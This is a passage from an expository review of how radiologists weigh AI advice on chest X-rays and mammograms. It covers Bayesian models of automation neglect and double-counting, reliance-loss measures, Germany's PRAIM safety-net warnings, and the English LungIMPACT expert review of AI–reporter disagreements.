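Average accuracy stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the scale. The AI also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been unsure and reduced it among those who had been confident that nothing was there. Unfamiliarity with the tool is unlikely to explain these results, since every participant had studied 50 examples of its output and passed a comprehension test, and only 16% thought it inaccurate. A cash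 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

A reader who used information perfectly would not become less accurate, on average, when given more of it, because they would ignore anything useless. The losses in the middle of the scale therefore mean that radiologists were misusing the AI's output, and the researchers tried to find out how.

### Deriving the ideal estimate

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is simplest in odds. A probability of 40% is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. If H stands for what the radiologist has learned from the case and A for the AI's output, then

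odds given H and A = odds given H × [P(A | finding present, H) ÷ P(A | finding absent, H)]

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often the AI gives this output when the finding is present and when it is absent, among cases that look the same to the radiologist. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds given H and A = log-odds given H + log(likelihood ratio)

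To describe real radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues put a weight on each term:

reported log-odds = d × log-odds given H + b × log(likelihood ratio)

An ideal reader has d = 1 and b = 1. In nominal review, d would be 0 because the final answer would depend on the AI alone. A radiologist whose b is smaller than d underweights the AI, an error the researchers call automation neglect.

Radiologists can also err by using the wrong likelihood ratio. They may compare how often the AI gives this output in all patients with the finding and all patients without it, when they should compare only patients whose X-rays look like this one. Because the radiologist's and the AI's estimates come from the same image, a shadow that raises one will tend to raise the other, and a radiologist who ignores this overlap counts the shadow twice. The general ratio would be fine if the AI's evidence were independent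 of the radiologist's, given whether the finding is present.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the probability of the finding at 40%, while a well-calibrated AI puts it at 30%. Across all patients, an AI output of 30% raises the odds from 10:90 to 30:70, a likelihood ratio of 3.86. But suppose that among X-rays this radiologist rates at 40%, the AI gives an output of 30% for 16% of those with the finding and 20% of those without it. The correct ratio for updating the radiologist's 40% is then 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8. The radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so the AI's output of only 30% from the same shadow is mild evidence against the finding.

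The table shows what different readers would report. To show underweighting, it sets b to 0.26, the researchers' estimate for real radiologists, and keeps d at 1.

| Reader | Odds multiplied by | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 1 | 40% |
| Ideal | 0.80 | 35% |
| Underweights the AI | 0.80^0.26 = 0.94 | 39% |
| Treats the AI as independent evidence | 3.86 | 72% |
| Does both | 3.86^0.26 = 1.42 | 49% |

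Underweighting alone moves the estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so the reader still does better than without the AI. Treating the AI as independent can move the estimate in the wrong direction. The reader who makes both errors ends at 49%, although the radiologist and the AI had both started below that and the correct revision was downwards. (The weight of advice, which ignores direction, would be 0.9 here, as if the radiologist had almost fully adopted the AI's estimate.)

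A radiologist can discount the AI and double-count the evidence at the same time, because the discount affects how strongly they react and the double-counting affects what they react to. They might adjust only a little because the AI is software, but still adjust upwards because 30% is well above the usual 10%. In this example, the discount reduces the error from double-counting. A training course that persuaded the radiologist to trust the AI more, without explaining the overlap in evidence, would push the answer from 49% towards 72%.

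Real radiologists behaved much like the reader who makes both errors. Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of the model, using data from the 68 radiologists who read the same cases with and without AI. The version in which radiologists treat the AI as independent evidence fitted best, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists' estimates rose on average, whereas the ideal reader's would have fallen. In 22.5% of readings, treating the AI as independent would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction. In those readings, seeing the AI's probability moved radiologists' estimates 0.042 further from the panel's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, while an ideal reader's would have moved 0.085 closer.

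A d of 0.88 is strong evidence against nominal review in this experiment. Radiologists gave their own reading nearly full weight and the AI's about a quarter of the ideal weight. However, they answered finding by finding on a research interface, with no queue of patients waiting.

The ideal is an estimate, because nobody can observe everything a radiologist noticed. The researchers instead used the probabilities that each radiologist gave without AI, and trained a statistical model to predict the panel's answer from those and the AI's probability. If a radiologist saw something that the sliders did not capture, the calculated ideal for that case is wrong. The researchers also chose this method after registering their plans for the experiment. They tested one alternative explanation, that radiologists readily raise their estimates but are afraid to lower them because they might be sued for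 a missed finding. It fitted the data worse, since radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI gave a finding a very low probability.

### Following the AI too rarely, or on the wrong cases

A final report often gives a yes-or-no answer, so a radiologist who disagrees with the AI has to choose between their two answers. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) derive an ideal for that choice. They measure reliance by the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. They separate the loss from switching too often or too rarely from the loss from switching on the wrong cases.

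In the hypothetical record of 1,000 cases, Clinician C disagreed with the AI in 100. The AI was right in 60 of those, and Clinician C switched to its answer in 40. Suppose 50 of the disagreements involved sharp images and 50 involved blurred ones, and the AI was right on 45 of the sharp images and 15 of the blurred ones. The best policy is to follow the AI on sharp images and keep one's own answer on blurred ones.

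| Policy | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always keep the first answer | 930 |
| Always follow the AI | 950 |
| Best choice for each kind of image | 970 |
| Best choice while following the AI in only 40 disagreements | 962 |
| Clinician C | 950 |

Clinician C made 20 fewer correct decisions than the best policy would have. Eight of these were lost by following the AI in 40 disagreements instead of 50, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 12 are discrimination loss, because someone who followed the AI just as often, but on the right cases, would have made 962 correct decisions. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by 20, the gap between the best policy and the better of the two fixed policies (950 correct decisions). The results are 40% and 60%, which together mean that Clinician C's review captured none of the available benefit.

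The two losses call for different remedies. A clinician with a large reliance loss may need to know how accurate the AI is overall, while one with a large discrimination loss needs help recognising the cases on which it fails. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions and found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal but lost little by doing so. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment with hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two barely improved on always following the AI. Participants therefore could not have shown the value of human review on that task, however carefully they judged.

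Under this framework, following wrong advice is not always over-reliance, even though the usual definition counts it as such. The best policy in the table still follows wrong advice on 5 sharp images, because trusting the AI was the better choice given what each image showed. A hospital can't reasonably expect its radiologists to reject every wrong recommendation, because the evidence doesn't always show which ones are wrong. Real cases don't divide neatly into two groups, so the ideal is harder to determine. When every case is unique, Guo and colleagues can only bracket it between an estimate that is too generous and one that is too strict.

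### The cost of keeping a first answer

The veterinary experiment by Fogliato and colleagues shows how much accuracy readers can lose by relying too little on an AI. The sequential readers switched to the AI's answer in only about 5% of their disagreements with it. Their final answers were right on 90% of findings, compared with 94% for the AI, and still differed from the AI's on 11%. Because each finding has a yes-or-no answer, one side must be right whenever they differ. The AI was therefore right and the readers wrong on about 7.5% of all findings, while the reverse was true on about 3.5%, so the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements that remained.

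Those figures depend on the experiment's disputed reference standard, but they make it harder to interpret the sequential readers' tendency to keep their answers as independent judgment. A reader who weighed each disagreement on its merits would probably have changed more than one answer in twenty.

The concurrent readers followed the AI's flags more than the sequential readers did, but mainly for non-critical findings. They reported 76% of the non-critical findings that the AI flagged, compared with 65% for the sequential readers. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. The extra influence was also limited to findings on which experts often disagree. This is close to ideal use of the AI, since advice helps most where a reader's own judgment is weakest. But the concurrent readers' overall accuracy was only one percentage point higher, at 91%, partly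 because they also followed more of the AI's wrong flags.

Seeing the AI first also made the readers agree with each other more. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for unanimity, was 0.55 among concurrent readers and 0.49 among sequential ones. Some of the extra agreement may come from better diagnosis, and some presumably comes from the AI's influence on all of them. If two radiologists have seen the same AI flag, the second one's agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, just as a radiologist's agreement with the AI is weaker confirmation when both rely on the same shadow.

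### Who gains from the AI

In the chest X-ray experiment, AI improved the average performance of 48% of the radiologists. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 of the participants and found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve.

In June 2026 an economist posted *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), a reanalysis of all 227 radiologists that adds a second trait, calibration. Calibration is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their average accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of five points. Martin looked at 15 findings, most of them absent in most patients, and counted any probability above 50% as a yes. Measured this way, accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with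 it.

A radiologist who happened to do unusually badly without AI would look both weak and much improved by the AI. To avoid this, Martin measured each radiologist's accuracy and calibration on cases other than the one used to measure the improvement. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation more accurate (a typical difference between radiologists) gained 0.69 percentage points less from the AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. Both effects are about as large as the average gain.

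The calibration result fits the benchmark, because radiologists need to know when to doubt their first impression to decide when to defer. But the result is not yet well established. Among the Vietnamese radiologists, who gave the cleanest comparison, the association shrank to 0.15 points and was not significant. It also lost significance when Martin used a finer measure of calibration. The main measure compares only averages, so a radiologist who is overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones can score perfectly on it.

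### Giving each case to the AI or to the radiologist

If radiologists gain so little from seeing the AI's output, a hospital could stop showing it to them and divide the work. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the chest X-ray study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for separate roles in a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves", Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). In two of the editorial's three models, the AI and the radiologist do different tasks on the same case. The AI might, for example, summarise the patient's records before the radiologist interprets the image. In the third, the AI handles some cases alone, the radiologist handles others, and they share the rest. Rajpurkar and Topol present separation as a way to avoid both automation neglect and automation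 bias, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide airspace opacity cases between radiologists and the AI, assigning each case by the AI's probability and counting a radiologist's reading as a $10 cost. If the harm from a missed finding is valued at less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI. This is because the AI did better alone than with a radiologist when it was nearly certain of a negative, and radiologists did better without seeing its output when it was unsure. Radiologists who combined the information ideally would work with the AI on many more cases.

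Two later studies also support automating some cases, but give less clear support for hiding the AI's output. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had online participants check facts. The best policy they found was to automate the cases on which the AI was confident and show people its prediction on the rest, though showing it added almost nothing. They attributed people's weak response to the AI more to overconfidence in their own information than to distrust of the AI. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a system on the Collab-CXR data to assign each decision to the AI, the radiologist or both. With no penalty for using a radiologist's time, the system involved a radiologist in 94% of decisions about airspace opacity. The share fell to 8% with a penalty of 0.05, on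 a scale where the penalty for a completely wrong probability is 1, and to zero with a penalty of 0.10. The test used only 65 X-rays, but it shows that the amount of human review depends heavily on the penalty a planner chooses.

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, objects that a less accurate reader can still catch what a more accurate one misses. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, he imagines an AI that detects 95% of lung nodules and radiologists who detect 90%. Out of 1,000 nodules, the AI reading alone would miss 50. Radiologists would find 45 of those 50 if their misses were unrelated to the AI's, but fewer if the nodules that are hard for the AI are also hard for people.

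The value of a second reader therefore depends on the same overlap that leads radiologists to double-count evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically how the degree of overlap and the AI's ability determine whether its advice helps or impairs people. Agarwal and colleagues' calculation already includes the kind of AI errors that Langlotz describes radiologists catching. It still favours the AI alone on its most confident negatives, because radiologists introduced more errors than they corrected. But that result is an average over 324 patients from one hospital system, and a new scanner or a different mix of patients could cause AI errors that radiologists would notice but the calculation did not include.

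The calculation also covers only one finding at a time. Ruling out airspace opacity does not rule out a broken rib, so a hospital could safely withhold the X-ray from a radiologist only if the AI were reliable for everything in it that might matter.

If a hospital divides cases between radiologists and the AI, the radiologists' independence is guaranteed on their share because they have no AI output to defer to. No clinician judges the AI's cases, so the hospital would have no overrides or discordant reports to show that the software was failing. To detect failures, it would have to send radiologists a random sample of the AI's cases, without the AI's answers, and compare the results.

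## German breast screening: records of accepted and rejected AI warnings

In PRAIM, an observational study of Germany's breast screening programme, radiologists read many thousands of mammograms without seeing the AI's results, which the software computed in the background. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe the study in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software came from Vara, a Berlin company whose chief technology officer co-wrote the paper.

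Two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Each radiologist could choose, for every examination, between Vara's viewer, which displays the AI's results, and a standard viewer without them. An examination belonged to the AI group (260,739 women) if at least one radiologist submitted the report through Vara's viewer, and otherwise to the control group (201,079 women). In 59% of the AI group, only one radiologist used Vara's viewer, so the other could not see the AI's results.

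### A tag before the reading, a warning after it

Vara's viewer has two AI functions. The first attaches a "normal" tag to examinations that the software rates as very unlikely to show cancer, which made up 57% of the total. The radiologist can see the tag in the worklist before opening the images. The second, called the safety net, covers the 1.5% of examinations that the software rates as most suspicious. The radiologist first reads these without a warning. If the radiologist calls the examination unsuspicious, a warning appears with the suspicious area marked. The radiologist must then either reject the warning or accept it and change the assessment.

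Each warning therefore leaves a record of the radiologist's first decision, the AI's advice and the radiologist's final decision, as sequential reading does in an experiment. With the tag, there is no first decision to record, because the AI's advice is on the screen before the radiologist decides.

The AI can influence even the radiologist's first decision, before any warning appears. A radiologist using Vara's viewer can see that an examination has no "normal" tag and may search it more carefully. They also know that a warning will follow if they overlook something highly suspicious, so they may search less carefully. Eisemann and colleagues did not measure either effect.

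A warning appears only when the radiologist has found nothing suspicious, so it can raise a suspicion but cannot remove one. In the Swedish experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, AI output seems to have led radiologists to drop suspicions, and the "normal" tag could have the same effect. Eisemann and colleagues count this as a possible benefit, since the tag "may exploit automation bias" and so prevent needless recalls.

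### From 3,959 alerts to 204 cancers

The table follows the safety net through the AI group.

| Stage | Examinations | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 | |
| Radiologist called it unsuspicious, so the warning appeared | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 | 48% |
| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
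| Further tests confirmed cancer | 204 | 38% |

As a group, the radiologists accepted some warnings and rejected others, but the published counts don't show whether each radiologist judged the warnings case by case. The counts combine all the radiologists, so the same 48% would result if about half of them accepted every warning and the rest rejected every one.

In practice, radiologists rejected more than half of the warnings, which shows how unrealistic an earlier simulation was. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the idea behind the two functions on past mammograms and calculated that it would raise a radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0. They assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification the AI made, to avoid guessing how people would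 respond.

Most of the warnings radiologists accepted did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. In 536 cases the woman was not recalled, and in another 337 she was recalled but had no confirmed cancer. Accepting the warning could still have been sensible in many of these cases, because it only sent the examination to colleagues for discussion, which was reasonable if the radiologist thought cancer was unlikely but possible.

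Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise". The published counts do not fully support this, because a second radiologist also read each examination and might have flagged it without any warning. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* (Skaane, Østerås and colleagues, 2023) reports a Norwegian trial in which one of the two readers had missed 52 of the 175 cancers that double reading found on ordinary digital mammograms. Many of the 204 were probably still extra detections, since they amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, and the AI group had 1.0 more detected cancers per 1,000 than the control group after adjustment for differences between the groups (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7).

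### The 1,156 rejected warnings

Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the 1,156 rejections could be correct decisions or missed opportunities. The second radiologist may still have referred some of these cases to a consensus conference. Eisemann and colleagues planned to investigate the rejections after two to three years. Three years have passed since the last examinations, but no one appears to have published how many of the women had cancer.

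The Swedish MASAI trial of AI-supported screening has completed its two-year follow-up. Lund University reports 82 interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds) with AI support and 93 without. Such totals can help researchers judge whether a programme misses more cancers when it uses AI, but not whether radiologists were right to reject particular pieces of advice.

The number of cancers after rejected warnings is missing, and without it we can't tell whether the German radiologists could distinguish good warnings from bad ones. Cancer was confirmed after 18.9% of the accepted warnings. If it was equally common after the rejected ones, which would mean 219 cancers, the radiologists did no better than chance. The table gives the results for 219 cancers and for three smaller numbers. It counts a warning as correct if the woman had cancer, and it assumes that doctors missed no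 cancers among the 873 women with an accepted warning but no diagnosis.

| Assumed cancers among the rejected warnings | Correct warnings accepted | Wrong warnings accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | 44% | 1.4 |
| 50 | 80% | 44% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 67% | 45% | 0.6 |
| 219 | 48% | 48% | 0 |

Norwegian data point towards the smaller numbers. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran Vara's software on mammograms that radiologists had read without AI. Among the 1% of examinations with the highest safety-net scores, the radiologists had passed roughly 4,000 as normal, judging by the published consensus rates, and 96 of these were followed by an interval cancer within two years. At that rate, between 20 and 30 of the 1,156 rejected German warnings would have been followed by an interval cancer. The true number could be lower, because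 the German radiologists had seen the warnings and presumably accepted the most convincing ones, or higher, because the Norwegian figure leaves out cancers found at the next screening round.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) included next-round cancers. Pairs of British readers settled cases from past screening in which a Google AI system had replaced the second reader. They overruled the AI's recommendation to recall 2,400 women, 93 of whom (3.9%) were found to have cancer over 39 months of follow-up. At the same rate, 45 of the 1,156 German warnings would have been for women with cancer. This is only a rough guide, because the AI systems and the tasks differ.

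Overruling the AI on a woman with cancer was sometimes reasonable. Warren and colleagues knew the tumour's location in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked the wrong place. A reader who examined the marked area and found nothing there was right about the mark. An investigator following up the German warnings would also need to compare the AI's marks with the tumours' locations. Otherwise, the count of wrongly rejected advice would include many well-founded rejections.

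A record of the radiologist's reasons would also help. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scottish study in which the AI's results were hidden until routine reading was over. Senior readers then reviewed 1,345 examinations that only the AI had recommended recalling. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer, and dismissed the other 1,290 recommendations. In 54% of the dismissals, the reason was that there was no notable change from earlier mammograms. The AI did not take earlier mammograms into account, so these readers had based their decisions on evidence it had not considered.

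The Scottish readers dismissed 96% of their AI's recommendations and the German radiologists 52% of theirs. This does not necessarily mean the Scottish readers were more independent, because a sensible reader would reject far more of the Scottish recommendations. The Scottish AI flagged 12% of all women for extra review, and fewer than 1% of those flagged had cancer. In Germany, warnings appeared in 0.9% of examinations, and 9% of those warnings led to a cancer diagnosis.

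Even complete follow-up of the PRAIM study would provide little evidence about any one radiologist. The 110 radiologists in the AI group received an average of about 20 warnings each, of which about two led to a confirmed cancer. Larger records should now exist. Vara's *PRAIM*, an undated company statement, reports that the software is used in 40% of Germany's screening centres, with more than 80,000 mammograms a month. If those are complete examinations and warnings appear as often as they did in the study, radiologists now respond to nearly 700 warnings a month.

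### What reading time can show

Vara's viewer recorded how long radiologists spent on each examination. The median was 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds for unclassified ones and 99 seconds for safety-net examinations.

Radiologists can read four images in sixteen seconds even without AI. Skaane and colleagues had automatic timings for eight radiologists in Oslo. On normal mammograms read without computer assistance, the median time was 25 seconds overall, and individual radiologists' medians ranged from 14 to 48 seconds. The tagged examinations in Germany were also mostly easy, so they would have taken less time than the others even if the radiologists had ignored the tag. Timings from the control group could have separated the effect of the tag from the effect of easy images, but Eisemann and colleagues had no technical means of collecting them.

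The 99 seconds are just as ambiguous, because radiologists may have spent the extra time looking again after a warning, or the images may have needed more study anyway. In Oslo, readers without computer assistance took a median of 88 seconds on the cancers they detected. The time between a warning and the radiologist's response would be more informative than the total reading time.

A quick reading is not a reliable sign of error either. The Oslo readers spent a median of 32 seconds on the cancers they missed, longer than they spent on normal mammograms. Of 50 cancers that one reader detected and the other missed, only 10 were missed in less time than a typical reading of a normal mammogram.

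In the Scottish study, a member of the team timed the extra reviews with a stopwatch. The readers spent no more than 30 seconds on 848 of the 1,345 examinations and recalled seven of those women (0.8%). When they spent one to two minutes, they recalled 17%. De Vries and colleagues take the quick dismissals as a sign that senior readers could assess the AI's opinion critically and override it fast. But readers who dismissed the recommendations out of habit would have taken about as long. Three of the seven women recalled after a quick review had cancer, so at least some of the quick reviews involved real assessment. Longer reviews don't prove that readers were more diligent, since a reader who notices something worrying will keep looking.

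Reading times are most useful for identifying readings too short to have been real. Nobody can search four mammograms in two seconds, so a hospital would learn more from a count of such readings than from the median reading time. Like the eye-tracking data from the mammography experiments, reading times cannot explain why a radiologist reached a decision.

### Reading with and without the tag

The software also rated the control group's examinations, but no radiologist saw those ratings. This allows a comparison of what happened to examinations tagged "normal" when at least one reader could see the tag and when neither could. Eisemann and colleagues publish the counts but do not make this comparison. The rates, ratios and intervals below are new calculations from their counts and are not adjusted for differences between the groups.

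| Outcome for examinations the AI rated normal | AI group (154,891) | Control group (107,164) | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) | 1.02 (0.99 to 1.05) |
| Recall | 1,905 (1.23%) | 1,162 (1.08%) | 1.13 (1.05 to 1.22) |
| Biopsy | 82 (0.053%) | 86 (0.080%) | 0.66 (0.49 to 0.89) |
| Confirmed cancer | 20 (0.013%) | 25 (0.023%) | 0.55 (0.29 to 1.04) |

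The AI group had about as many consensus conferences as the control group. It should have had fewer if radiologists had simply approved whatever carried a tag. The AI group also had slightly more recalls, so these raw figures are not evidence that the tag prevents needless recalls.

Double reading makes the first result harder to interpret. Often only one radiologist could see the tag, and the other could still send the examination to a conference, so the 8,032 conferences can't all be counted as overrides of the AI. Even so, complete deference should have visibly lowered the conference rate. If most conferences on these examinations begin with a suspicion from only one of the two readers, a reader who approved every tagged examination would eliminate about half of them. The rate would then fall from 5.1% to roughly 2.5%, or to zero if both readers approved every tagged examination.

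Differences between the radiologists who favoured each viewer could easily hide a modest amount of deference. Rates of referral to consensus vary widely, from 4.6% to 12.7% of examinations across the ten Norwegian centres that Hovda and colleagues studied.

The cancer counts are more worrying. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the AI group's tagged examinations, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. They may have overlooked the other 16 because of the tag. But the interval for the ratio just includes 1, so the gap could also be due to chance.

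It could also come from how radiologists chose their viewer. They could see the tag in the worklist before choosing, and some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to the standard one for the rest. Restricting the comparison to examinations rated normal removes that difference, but radiologists had other reasons to switch. For part of the study, Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images together, and radiologists had trouble displaying annotations from different viewers at consensus conferences. A radiologist who noticed something suspicious on a tagged examination therefore had reasons to submit the report through the standard viewer. If the second radiologist also used the standard viewer, the examination and any cancer in it would count towards the control group.

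In their main analysis, Eisemann and colleagues dealt with this problem by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the radiologists involved and the AI's rating. They released anonymised data on individual women, so other researchers could try the same adjustment on the tagged examinations alone. The most informative comparison would use only tagged examinations where both radiologists saw the tag or neither did. It would also need later diagnoses, because a low number of detected cancers can mean that few women had cancer or that radiologists missed more cancers.

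Radiologists' review of the tagged examinations added little to the programme's results. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if no radiologist had read them, the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and its recall rate would have been 15% lower than the control group's. This small contribution is not evidence that the review was nominal, because these examinations contained few cancers for even a careful reader to find.

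In the Norwegian data, a normal tag was rarely plainly wrong. With the software set to rate 70% of examinations as normal, Hovda and colleagues found that those examinations included 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had detected at screening. In 12 of the 107, both radiologists had independently recorded at least intermediate suspicion. Those 12 would be a good test of whether a radiologist still searches a tagged mammogram, but such cases occur only about once in every 85,000 examinations, so a screening programme that wanted to run the test would have to plant them.

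## English chest X-rays: expert review of disagreements between AI and reporter

Nobody has yet published what happened to the German women whose AI warnings were rejected. An English trial of chest X-rays went further in checking such decisions by having experienced reviewers re-examine most of the X-rays on which the AI and the written report differed. Researchers call such a difference a "discordance" and use "adjudication" to mean settling it with a further opinion.

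*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the LungIMPACT trial, which covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors requested at five NHS trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. Qure.ai's qXR software checked each X-ray for 29 kinds of finding. A reporter, either a radiologist or a radiographer trained to interpret images, then wrote the report with the AI's marks available.

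On randomly chosen days, the software also alerted staff to abnormal X-rays so that they could read those first. This cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34, but it made no significant difference to how soon patients had a CT scan or a lung cancer diagnosis. Reporters had the AI's output on all days, so the trial contains no unaided readings.

### From disagreements to errors

The AI and the report differed on 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). An X-ray counted as a disagreement if they differed on any of the many findings, so the total can be high even when disagreement on each finding is rare. If disagreements were independent, a rate of 1.2% per finding would produce at least one on about 30% of X-rays.

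Some of the disagreements may have been about what to include in a report. Software extracted the findings from the text of each report, according to the trial's protocol, Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust's *Impact of immediate AI enabled patient triage to chest CT* (2023). A reporter who noticed a slightly curved spine but didn't think it worth mentioning would presumably have counted as disagreeing with an AI that listed it.

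Human reporters also disagree about chest X-rays. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), radiographers and radiologists at a London hospital separately reported the same 8,258 X-rays without AI. The two reports differed on 1,361 of them (16.5%).

Expert review of disagreements between a clinician and an AI can help estimate how often each was right. In the earlier example, Clinicians A and B each overrode the AI 50 times, but accurate reviewers would side with A in 40 of A's overrides and with B in only 3 of B's.

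The LungIMPACT reviewers assessed 26,505 of the 28,261 discordant X-rays. The other 1,756 involved only less serious findings, for which the trial limited the number of reviews.

| Reviewers' conclusion | X-rays | Lung cancers diagnosed later |
|---|---|---|
| No actionable finding | 21,511 | 57 |
| Suspected lung cancer | 672 | 232 |
| Lung nodule needing a CT scan | 559 | 52 |
| Other finding needing action | 3,763 | 37 |

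Woznitza and colleagues state that the reviewers identified actionable findings in 6,750 cases (23.9%). That number counts every discordant X-ray outside the top row, including the 1,756 that nobody reviewed. Without those, the remaining three rows add up to 4,994, or 18.8% of the X-rays reviewed.

Even the lower figure is not a count of reporters' mistakes, because a reviewer's recommendation applied to the whole X-ray and the reporter may already have made the same one. For example, the AI and the reporter might both identify a suspicious mass, while only the AI reports an enlarged heart. The X-ray would be discordant, and if the reviewer recommended a CT scan for the mass, it would count as actionable even though the reporter missed nothing urgent. Such overlap must have been common. Reviewers suspected lung cancer in 232 people who turned out to have it, but among all the people with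 lung cancer, only 53 had an X-ray that the reporter called normal and the AI called abnormal.

The results for each finding compare the AI with the reviewers but omit the reporter. The AI reported a nodule on 7,089 of the discordant X-rays, and the reviewers confirmed it on 1,306 (18%), so reporters often had good reason to reject the AI's nodules. But the 7,089 may include X-rays on which the reporter accepted the nodule and that were discordant for some other reason. To measure the reporters' judgment, an investigator would need the AI's, the reporter's and the reviewer's answers for each disputed finding.

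Woznitza and colleagues write that the AI was right and the reporter wrong in a small number of disagreements, which they have not yet fully counted. They know of "only a few" definite reporter errors. After more than 26,000 reviews, there is no published rate at which reporters wrongly rejected the AI's findings.

### What the reviewers knew

A reviewer who knows which opinion came from a colleague and which from software may favour one for that reason. The 2022 trial avoided this because its thoracic radiologists did not know who had written each report. They judged 61.6% of the radiographers' disputed reports accurate, and 61.1% of the radiologists'.

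The LungIMPACT paper does not state whether its reviewers were blinded in this way, and the protocol makes such blinding unlikely. It called for review when a reporter had rejected an AI flag, so a reviewer who knew this rule could infer which opinion was the AI's and which was the reporter's. The reviewers were local radiologists and reporting radiographers, so they may also have known the reporters whose work they were checking.

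The arrangement made sense as a safety check. The protocol called for weekly reviews so that the hospital could call back patients whose X-rays looked suspicious, and a reviewer should have all the available information for that. To measure which reading was right, it would have been better to present both in the same format and to mix in cases where only the reporter had found something.

The reviewers' conclusions were informative but far from perfect. Of the 672 X-rays on which they suspected lung cancer, 35% belonged to people who were later diagnosed with it. The figure was 0.3% for X-rays on which they saw nothing actionable, compared with 0.6% for the whole trial. Even so, 57 cancers were diagnosed after a reviewer had cleared the X-ray. Some of those tumours may have been invisible at the time, and the reviewers may have overlooked others.

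### Cancers after a normal report

Woznitza and colleagues also looked back at the readings for the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They counted a reading as normal if it recorded no findings at all.

| AI's reading | Reporter's reading | People with lung cancer | Median days from X-ray to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
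| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

The 53 people in the second row raise the most doubt about whether reporters weigh the AI's findings carefully. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, says this group needs urgent investigation because some of the cancers might have been diagnosed at an earlier stage.

But the reporter may not have been wrong in all of these cases. "Abnormal" could mean any of the 29 findings, so the AI may have flagged an enlarged heart in a patient whose tumour was somewhere else. Warren and colleagues found many such mismatches in British mammography, but the LungIMPACT figures do not show how often the AI's mark matched the tumour.

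The tumour may also have been impossible to see on the X-ray. *The diagnostic performance of chest radiographs for lung malignancy* (Dwyer-Hemmings and Fairhead, 2021) pooled five studies of patients with symptoms and found that chest X-rays detect about 81% of lung cancers. Many people with a normal report therefore have a cancer that no reporter could reasonably have identified.

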